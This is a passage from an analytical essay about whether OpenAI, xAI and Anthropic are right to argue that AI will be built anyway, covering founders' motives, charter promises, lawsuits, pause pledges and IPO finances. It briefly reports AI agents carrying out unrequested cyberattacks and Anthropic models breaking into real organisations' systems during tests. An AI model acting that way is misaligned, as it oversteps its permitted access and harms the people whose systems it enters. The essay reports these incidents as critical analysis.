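By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that it needed far more money than a charity could easily raise. That July, Sutskever told Musk that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years and that in as little as four there might be a real chance of waking up one morning to AGI. Neither happened in that time, but the forecasts mattered because a laboratory that expects AGI within a few years can't wait for slow fundraising.

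Musk also sent his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He suggested that this was another reason to change course, so a fear that had helped to justify founding the laboratory now helped to justify speeding up its work. The risk of theft was also a reason to develop less, since there would be less to steal.

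The founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company and argued about who would control it. Brockman reported that Musk seemed unwilling to accept less than 50% to 60% of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. He also wrote that 25% of the influence was the least he would be comfortable with.

Brockman and Sutskever replied on 20 September in a letter to Musk and Altman. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their decisions. Musk ended the discussions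 within ten minutes, saying he felt like a fool providing free funding for their start-up.

The letter is among the best evidence about motive in the dispute, because it was private and self-critical. It also undermines the better-builder claim, since the founders, who didn't trust Google with AGI in 2015, didn't trust each other with it after two years of working together.

Musk then proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. In an email quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), he called Tesla the only path with any hope of matching Google, though he thought even its chance was small. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering compared with Google at zero unless it dramatically changed its spending and execution. OpenAI later made such changes, with much of the money coming from a source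 Musk hadn't expected.

### A promise to stop competing

In its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it feared a race in the last stages of AGI development, with no time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

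This was an unusual promise for a developer. People who say they are building a technology only to keep it out of worse hands should be glad to hand the work over to someone equally good, and the clause committed OpenAI to doing so. It would also have reduced the harm from racing at the stage the founders considered most dangerous.

The stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter is hard to apply. OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chances of success on a secret project and judge whether that rival was value-aligned. Its founders had started the company because they thought Google wasn't. The clause also covers only careful competitors, which leaves OpenAI free to keep racing if a reckless one is ahead, and the inevitability argument is nearly always about a reckless competitor.

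In the same document, OpenAI argued that it had to build AI at the cutting edge to deal with AGI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This at least addresses the premise about better uses of effort, but nobody had suggested that advocacy alone would be sufficient. The relevant comparison was between one more leading laboratory and the same people and money devoted to safety research, regulation and agreements with DeepMind.

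### What happened to the promise

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft, whose investment had passed $13 billion by 2024. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, Microsoft's share of the profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment, and it had no seat on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the company's later restructuring, quotes the for-profit arm's operating agreement, which put the mission and the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

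These protections lasted until OpenAI needed more money. In late 2024, investors provided another $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company without profit caps. OpenAI says its structure had to change to attract the capital its mission required. It also points out that Musk had suggested an ordinary corporation alongside a nonprofit as early as November 2015.

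OpenAI's history makes it harder to believe that a company can compete to build AI and still be free to be careful. Its founders thought that they had to be near the front of the field to have any influence, that staying there required billions of dollars, and that investors wouldn't provide that much on a charity's terms. Each conclusion was reasonable given the one before, but acting on them removed much of what was supposed to make OpenAI different from Google.

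OpenAI originally proposed to leave its nonprofit with no control over the business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit, prevented this. Under the agreement of October 2025, the nonprofit appoints the directors of the new company, a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

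The promise to stop and assist also survived, at least formally. One of the state's conditions is that the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain welcomed this but pointed out that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

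The campaigners also noticed that the nonprofit, which can halt a release, has a financial reason to prefer speed. It owns 26% of the company and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The nonprofit and the company also share almost all their board members. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* judged the outcome a relative win on governance but an enormous loss on the profit caps, which might eventually have given the nonprofit trillions of dollars.

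Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest version no longer mentions safety. OpenAI says the different wordings serve the same goal, and it still discusses safety elsewhere. The new wording is weak evidence about what the company does, since the safety committee's powers matter more than the mission statement.

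In April 2026, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, which set out five principles that he said guide OpenAI's work. They don't include a promise to stop competing with anyone, but he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is broader than the Charter's promise because it doesn't depend on a rival being ahead, but it commits OpenAI to much less. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* interprets one of the principles, adaptability, as reserving the right to change course. By June, OpenAI's public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) described the company's work as guided by these five principles.

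OpenAI has never publicly invoked the original clause. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman predicting that somebody will probably develop AGI during the current American president's term, which ends in January 2029. If he is right and a competitor is roughly level with OpenAI, that competitor could soon meet the clause's trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would then have to say whether it considers the competitor safety-conscious, and if not, why not.

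### What the trial settled

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of shifting the charity toward profit without his knowledge after he had given it $38 million. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had waited too long to sue, and that the judge accepted the verdict.

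The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict form had jurors skip that question if they found the claims were too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal note. The judge said substantial evidence supported this finding, as quoted in The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but that evidence concerned dates. The remaining claims are mostly about competition between the companies, so a ruling on them is unlikely to settle why anyone founded OpenAI.

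The proceedings therefore produced no official finding about motive, but the emails they made public suggest that the motives were mixed. Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all wrote about AGI's dangers in private, when they had little reason to pretend to one another. They also wrote about shares, titles, control and beating DeepMind.

### Musk starts another company

Musk incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. He also signed an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter called on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk announced xAI publicly on 12 July, before the six months were over.

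Critics see the letter as an attempt to hold OpenAI back while Musk caught up. The dates fit that reading, and the letter would not have constrained him, because a company without any models was not about to train one more powerful than GPT-4. But these facts don't prove the critics right, since someone can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still prepare to compete in case nobody adopts it. xAI's first models were also weaker than GPT-4, so Musk never broke the terms he had signed. His signature is poor evidence of his motive, because a sincere opponent and a calculating competitor would both have signed.

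When Musk launched xAI, he said he would pause the development of digital superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He distrusted the existing leaders, OpenAI and Google. He complained that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-seeking company under Microsoft's influence, and he still thought Page had been careless about safety. xAI would instead build an AI that sought the truth as far as possible. Musk reasoned that such a system would want to understand the universe and find humanity too interesting to destroy.

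That is a guess about how a very capable AI would behave, and a weak one, since people can harm what they are curious about, as when they dissect frogs. xAI's record also doesn't look like that of a more careful builder. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts. Days later, the company released Grok 4 without the kind of safety report that its main competitors usually publish. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had given $10 million in 2015, gave xAI a D for safety, below OpenAI's C and Google DeepMind's C−. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose.

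### A spectator or a participant

Musk explained his change of mind most clearly at a Y Combinator event in June 2025. He said that until recent years he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make the Terminator films real. Then he realised that the work was happening whether or not he did it, so he could be either a spectator or a participant, and he preferred to participate.

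This is the weak form of the inevitability argument. Musk didn't say there that AI would be safer if he took part. The choice he described also leaves out opposing AI, as he had done in 2017 when he urged a meeting of American state governors to regulate it before it was too late.

Musk's account of the delay is also only partly convincing. By the time he founded xAI, he had co-founded OpenAI, tried to take control of it and directed Tesla's large programme to develop AI for driverless cars. His account is more convincing on robots, since Tesla announced its humanoid robot, Optimus, only in August 2021, years after Boston Dynamics had shown one. But few companies were then trying to sell humanoid robots in large numbers, and many more have started since, some of them probably because Tesla did.

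At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. This sounds more like the curiosity that Rotblat noticed among his colleagues at Los Alamos than the indifference that critics take it to prove. It may also be only the resigned humour of someone who thinks he can't change the outcome, and a remark at a product launch is weak evidence of his attitude. In a podcast interview late in 2025, he said that he would slow down AI and robotics if he could, but that he couldn't.

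Musk could, however, slow down Tesla. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for him that could be worth about $1 trillion over ten years. It has twelve parts, each worth roughly 1% of the company. To earn a part, he has to raise Tesla's market value to a set level and meet one of twelve operating goals, which include delivering a million robots. He could therefore earn most of the award, but not all of it, without delivering the robots.

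The award gives Musk a strong reason to keep believing that others will build the robots anyway, but it doesn't show that his regret is false. He was already the richest person in the world, and someone with that belief might see no harm in being paid for the robots. Musk also argued for the award by saying that he didn't want to build what he called a robot army if shareholders could then remove him. In early 2024 he had asked for about 25% of the votes at Tesla before he would be comfortable making it a leader in AI and robotics, the same share of influence he had named as his minimum at OpenAI in 2017.

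### How reluctant the two men are

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both easily pass one of the five tests of professed reluctance. They warned about AI before OpenAI existed, so neither invented his fears to protect the company.

Altman and Musk differ more in what they have given up. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, which is very unusual for the head of such a valuable company, although he has invested in other firms that do business with it. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. That could be a real sacrifice, but analysts had already suggested that the sale might slip into 2027, and Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that OpenAI had raised $122 billion privately in March. The delay was therefore a smaller sacrifice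 than it would have been for a company short of cash. Musk's clearest sacrifice was the money he gave to OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, which was a small amount for him. If he delayed Optimus for several years because of his fears, that was a larger sacrifice, but only he can know his reasons.

OpenAI has published a condition under which it would stop competing, though the condition is hard to apply. The closest Musk has come to such a condition is his demand for enough votes at Tesla to protect his control. Meeting that demand would not stop Tesla's robots if they turned out to be dangerous.

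Musk has done more than Altman to prove the inevitability claim false. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful AI, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. His defenders can say that he had learned more about how such rules would work or had come to fear falling behind China, but the change also suited his company. In September 2026 both men endorsed pacing.

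There is little sign that either seriously compared building AI with other ways to reduce its dangers. Musk had at least tried some of those other ways, but he then spoke as if his only remaining options were to watch AI being built or to build it himself.

Altman's best defence is that in 2015 one company seemed likely to control the most powerful technology in history, and he helped to create an alternative. Even Not For Private Gain, which opposes what OpenAI has become, describes OpenAI's founding as an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI development. By releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI also showed voters and legislators what AI could do while it was still fairly harmless. Altman argues that society needs time to adapt to each new level of capability, and wouldn't get it if companies developed AI in secret.

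Altman is not very reluctant to build AI. His 2026 principles describe a future of flourishing and universal prosperity, and his strongest stated worry is who will hold the power. He uses the inevitability argument to justify the risks of a technology he otherwise wants. Musk's regret is easier to believe because he has repeatedly asked governments to restrain an industry he competes in, though he also sees benefits in AI (Fortune, 2023). Even if his regret is sincere, it does not make xAI a safer builder than the companies it set out to correct.

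### Founding companies on distrust

OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competitor in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023 because he trusted neither OpenAI nor Google. Sutskever helped remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, changed his mind within days, and left the following year. In June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to shield its work from the commercial pressures that other laboratories faced.

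Each founder may have been right to distrust the previous company. But distrust is a reason to restrain a company, and starting a second one doesn't restrain the first. Google kept developing AI after OpenAI appeared, and OpenAI kept going after Anthropic and xAI appeared. Each new company was supposed to make the average developer more careful, but it also added a competitor.

The people who found such companies also tend to be those most likely to overestimate their own judgement. Suppose ten people with the necessary money and skill each ask whether starting an AI laboratory would make the world safer. If nine decide that it wouldn't, the tenth can still start one, and that person will tend to be whoever thinks most highly of their own judgement. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A potential founder can guard against it by asking why so many people with the same fears decided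 not to build.

Altman's 2015 forecast was partly self-fulfilling. Google had built a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared but had kept it from the general public, partly out of concern for its reputation, much as it had withheld face search. After ChatGPT's success, Google declared an internal emergency and within four months opened its own chatbot to the public. The chief executive of Microsoft, which was funding OpenAI, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. Rivalry among the newer companies had a similar effect. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) judged that without the contest between those two companies, the boom in generative AI "might not have arrived so quickly".

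Without OpenAI, somebody else would very probably have built something like GPT-4 eventually, perhaps a few years later. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. Chips were improving quickly, and laboratories in several countries were working on the same problems. So Altman was probably right that AI was going to happen anyway. But he didn't consider in his email when it would happen or how many companies would be racing to build it, and OpenAI changed both.

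Those years might have mattered a great deal because in 2015 the leading developer had one serious rival at most. An agreement between two or three laboratories would have been far easier to reach than one among the many that now compete in the United States and China. Any one of today's companies can truthfully say that its withdrawal would change little because the others would continue. Altman, who was worried about Google in 2015, still warns that a "small handful of companies", which would now include OpenAI, could end up controlling superintelligence.

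## Anthropic

Anthropic has explained at greater length than OpenAI or xAI why people who fear AI should build it. Its explanation has changed since 2023, especially on whether anyone could slow AI down.

### Why safety research seemed to need a new company

*Core views on AI safety* appeared in March 2023, the month Anthropic began offering its Claude models to the public. In it, Anthropic wrote that it might prefer AI to advance slowly enough for the transition to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for the rapid progress it expected. It expected this because several of its founders had observed, while at OpenAI, that models improve predictably with more data and computing power.

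Anthropic said a major reason it existed was that safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models. Some dangers might appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to know whether a method will keep working as models grow. Anthropic expected that if future models turned out to be very dangerous, only people working with large models could prove it. Paying to use another company's model wouldn't be enough, because researchers need to look inside a model and retrain it.

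This argument implicitly depends on the inevitability claim, since studying dangerous models is urgent only if somebody is going to build them. It is also weaker than it was in 2023, because outside researchers now have much better access to models. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download and modify are on average only about four months behind the best closed ones. Outside researchers can look inside these models without founding a company to train their own, though they may miss dangers that appear first in the newest systems and can rarely afford the largest experiments.

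Anthropic admitted in the same document that safety research on large models might speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. It said this was why it generally didn't publish work that makes models more capable. It also described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control systems much more capable than people. In that case, it said, its job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such systems.

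The researcher Andy Matuschak found the document unpersuasive in *Anthropic*, his set of notes on it. He objected that the company didn't discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all have strong reasons to go faster, and that it didn't explain why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. In later writing, Anthropic answered the second objection more fully than the first.

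### From "coming regardless" to "untenable"

Anthropic introduces the inevitability claim with an "if" in its constitution for Claude, which it dates to January 2026. It also writes that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic says that it takes full responsibility for its actions regardless, and it apologises to Claude for any unnecessary harm it may be doing, in case its models can be harmed. It therefore claims that building AI is justified, and doesn't offer competition as an excuse.

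That same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the claim without the "if". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He gave three reasons, some stronger than others.

He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor. Like Bostrom's conjecture, this may be right over centuries, but it gives no date. He also wrote that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. This is the replaceability claim, and the evidence for it is good. According to Hürriyet Daily News, no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has remained the best for long. But this evidence doesn't show what would happen if all three companies stopped.

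Amodei also argued that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody has a meaningful way to make them stop. Yet he then proposed to slow those countries down for a few years by denying them chips and the machines that make chips. If outsiders control supplies that authoritarian states need, those states' progress depends partly on what outsiders do, and access to chips can be used in bargaining. Amodei could fairly reply that export controls only delay a country, but a delay of a few years is much of what an opponent of hasty development wants.

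In the same essay he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and "self-fulfilling". The belief that nobody can slow AI may be self-fulfilling too, as Altman's 2015 forecast partly was.

Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly. He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He had written in January that stronger evidence of danger might justify much more significant action, so this was consistent with his earlier view of what would be desirable. But he had changed his mind about what was possible. Authoritarian countries were still developing AI in September, yet he now had a plan for slowing its development. His claim in January was therefore too confident. By November he used the word "infeasible" only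 for stopping or pausing.

### What still depends on inevitability

Amodei wants AI to exist and objects only to careless or hasty development, though critics often describe Anthropic as building something it wishes did not exist. He wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. George, who opposed chemical weapons altogether, had no such reason to take his job.

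Anthropic's case therefore depends less on inevitability than its critics suggest. The table shows which of the company's choices still need a claim about what others will do to justify them.

| Anthropic's choice | What has to be true of others |
|---|---|
| To build AI at some point | Nothing, if safe AI is possible and the benefits are worth the remaining risk |
| To build it now, before anyone knows how to make it safe | Others will build it soon anyway |
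| To stay at or near the front | Rivals would otherwise lead, and would be less careful |
| To continue when rivals won't pause | Rivals would do much the same work if Anthropic stopped |
| To reject a pause that included everyone | Nothing, if a pause would be undesirable in itself |

The argument about authoritarian states supports having strong AI companies in democracies. OpenAI and Google would meet that need without Anthropic, so to justify its own existence the company also has to show that it makes the AI built in democracies safer.

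Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI at thezvi, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If everyone paused, fear of authoritarian states would no longer be a reason to object. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still refuse because of AI's benefits and because he thinks safe AI is possible. If so, Amodei should defend those two reasons as sufficient without appealing to inevitability.

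### Whether rivals follow Anthropic's example

The better-builder claim depends on the "Race to the Top". Amodei says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving other companies commercial reasons to adopt them, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He writes that customers and journalists sometimes apply the same pressure that job candidates do, and that detailed reports on risk help the public supervise the industry. He thinks people underestimate these effects because they happen implicitly and in many places at once.

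The best example is probably the policy Anthropic published in September 2023, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. The order fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic deserves only part of the credit. The evaluation group now called METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit.

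In September 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Mowshowitz calls the promise excellent but says that the companies are not giving evaluators all the access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

He also doubts that recruits always mean what they say. A candidate may praise one of Anthropic's safety practices to seem a good fit, and a rival may then overestimate how much applicants care about it. This would usually do no harm, and he expects the effects to be mostly good. A more serious problem is that the pressure works best on companies that want the same recruits and customers as Anthropic. xAI, for example, still released Grok 4 without the usual kind of safety report. If most of the danger comes from the least careful developer, influencing the others may reduce the total danger only slightly.

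### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which quickly became the best-known AI product. Anthropic waited until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so that releasing Claude would add less to the race. The delay is strong evidence of restraint, because no regulator or customer demanded it and the commercial cost was probably large. Before ChatGPT, though, nobody knew how popular chatbots would be, so the company may not have realised how much it was giving up.

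Later sacrifices are better documented but mostly concern who uses Claude and how. Amodei has said that Anthropic lost several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. These decisions show that Anthropic will lose money and political favour for a principle, but not that it is reluctant to build more capable models.

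That April it also gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. This did delay the model's general release, but a company can still use an unreleased model internally to help build the next one.

In its prospectus, the document a company gives to investors before selling shares, Anthropic warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic sacrifices progress for safety, since companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it sets the company back in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances that outsiders can't easily see.

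### Speeding up the field

Some of Anthropic's early supporters understood that it would avoid pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed GPT-4 on common tests. Claude Code, a programming tool it introduced in early 2025, became so popular that OpenAI and Google released similar tools within months.

Programming tools matter more here than most products because AI companies use them to build better AI. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic and was already substantially accelerating its work on the next generation of systems. In September he said this feedback was starting to happen across the industry, and he gave it as his first reason for slowing down. He wanted everyone to address the problem, which Anthropic had helped to create.

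Amodei also believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. If he is right, losing a year must be expensive too. Let r be the chance of catastrophe without Anthropic, and f the fraction of that chance that its influence removes. Let t be the number of years by which it brings critical models forward, and g the amount that each lost year adds to the chance. Ignoring any effect on whether such models arrive at all, Anthropic lowers the risk only if

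f × r > g × t.

The more risk each lost year adds, the less Anthropic can accelerate AI development and still reduce the overall risk. In an invented example, the risk is 10% and Anthropic's influence lowers it by a fifth, or two percentage points. If each lost year adds one point, Anthropic can bring critical models forward by almost two years and still do some good. But if each lost year adds four points, six months of acceleration cancels the whole benefit.

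His partial reply is that extra time would have been of little use in 2023. He writes that models were then so weak that studying them to learn about the dangers of later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This makes Anthropic's early acceleration look less harmful. But governments could have used those years to write laws and companies to negotiate, and neither needed advanced models to begin. The reply also doesn't apply to acceleration now, when he thinks time is most valuable.

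### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without the region's money, and that a business could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He wrote that Anthropic had failed to stop the industry from pursuing Gulf money and was stuck with the consequences as an individual company.

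Anthropic uses the same reasoning to justify building AI. Amodei would have preferred everyone to hold back, but since others wouldn't, he thought his company had to take part. He wrote this in a private memo, where he also predicted that people would accuse him of hypocrisy, so the memo is fairly good evidence that his regret was sincere.

It is awkward for the better-builder claim, however, because one of his main reasons for building AI is to stop authoritarian states from controlling it. He replied that Anthropic wanted purely financial investors and would still oppose putting large data centres in the region. The distinction is reasonable because a shareholder without special rights can't take the company's models or tell it what to do. But he acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give Gulf governments some influence. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's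 next funding round that September.

### The end of the pledge to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it dropped this promise and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's explanation, which is that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer study how to make it safe.

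A pause by one company might achieve little, but Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so it could have foreseen this objection. A defender could say that the company had hoped rivals would copy the promise or governments would make it law, and that neither had happened by 2026. Amodei had also written in January that the company's voluntary rules had repeatedly included lines that looked important in advance and silly afterwards. That is a good reason to redraw the lines but a weaker one to drop the promise to stop at them.

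The new explanation also fits badly with the race to the top. If a careful company's example can lead others to be more careful, the most careless developers shouldn't determine how fast the others move. Both can be true if companies copy easy practices, such as publishing safety reports, but not demanding ones, such as pausing. In that case, Anthropic's example was never likely to slow anyone down. Companies can also copy each other's looser commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI had already said that it might adjust its own safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones.

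In June 2026 Anthropic was more specific about what a joint pause would require. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, but pointed out that hostile countries had managed to limit nuclear weapons. This position is more useful than calling a slowdown untenable, because people can work on verification.

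### The share offering

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion, and raised another $26 billion through a private sale. The first day's closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued.

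CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.55 billion in the same months of 2025. About half of the 2026 total came between July and September. The company reported a net loss of about $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of this came from changes in the value of financial instruments, and its operating loss was about $1.26 billion. By the end of October, its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic Raises $81 Billion in Record IPO, Closes First Day at $97.17*.

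These finances make it harder for Amodei to keep his promise to stop if safe AI came to seem impossible. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) puts the company's contractual obligations at $895.4 billion. Hürriyet Daily News puts its firm commitments to rent chips and servers at $417 billion or more, which Anthropic must pay however its business does. It also reports that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic stopped releasing new models, it would probably lose customers quickly and still owe most of the money. It might keep its promise anyway, but its managers and the shareholders who bought in November now have a strong financial reason to doubt any evidence that safe AI is impossible.

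Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offering price, which would leave each founder with about $4 billion on average. Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. The pledge makes it hard to believe that the founders built the company mainly to get rich. It doesn't show that they are reluctant to build AI, and they still have a reason to want the share price to rise, since their charities would receive more. OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar interest in OpenAI's shares.

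Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that some safety advocates called Anthropic's IPO a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good" in an open letter that week.

### Warnings as marketing

A company that says its product might transform or destroy the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, which AI investors want to hear. Before ringing the stock exchange's opening bell on the day of the offering, Amodei spoke about the "gigantic difference" between paying little attention to AI safety and being obsessed with it. A governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Anthropic's proposal for a conditional pause as part of a broader strategy that includes defence work and cybersecurity. Speaking up doesn't seem to have harmed the company. Amodei noted in January that many people had warned him that supporting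 regulation could lead to unfavourable treatment, but that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold during the year it had done so.

His point was that a company can be honest without doing its business much harm, but that also means his honesty about AI policy was not much of a sacrifice. A warning can help sales and still be true, however, and some of Anthropic's statements are harder to explain as advertising. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, which is unlikely to reassure potential customers such as banks.

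Some critics also suspect Anthropic of seeking regulation to burden smaller competitors. The state laws it has supported in California and New York count against this, because they exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The warnings probably help Anthropic on balance, but its founders had these fears before they started the company, so they didn't invent them to sell Claude.

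### Whether a company that fears catastrophe should build

In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI goes really, really badly at 25%. Someone can argue that no private company, however careful, has the right to expose everybody to such a danger without their consent. This is a claim about duty, so pointing out that OpenAI would build AI anyway doesn't answer it. The judge in the Rocky Hill case gave the mining company much the same reply.

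But Amodei's figure describes AI in general, and most of that risk would exist without Anthropic. If the company lowers the risk, the people in danger are better off, and they might well agree to its work if they understood this. MacAskill defends the petrochemical engineer in the same way. The defence fails if the company raises the risk, and the public has only Anthropic's word that it doesn't. People who can't check an estimate have good reason to withhold their consent, so independent evaluation is much more important than another essay. Someone who thinks the duty is absolute would reject the defence even if the estimate were right.

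### Whether its standard of care is high enough

Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) so that it can also race to the top on safety, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because the safety standard Anthropic regards as the top is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei has also conceded that a company can have some of the same influence without being in the lead, which weakens the case for staying in the lead.

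The disagreement is about how safety depends on effort. If every improvement in care removes some of the risk, a company that is more careful than its rivals does some good even if it is far from perfect. But superintelligence may be more like Glover's election, with a threshold that developers either reach or miss. Improvements that leave every developer below the threshold would then achieve nothing, and the race would make the failure happen sooner.

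Amodei clearly believes something like the first picture, since he writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without explaining it. The incidents of 2026 don't show who is right, because nobody has yet built the kind of system the two men disagree about.

### How reluctant Anthropic is

Anthropic has given up more than OpenAI or xAI can show they have, if Amodei's figures are right and the company deliberately held Claude back in 2022. Its founders were also worried about AI before they had a stake in the company, but they still led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

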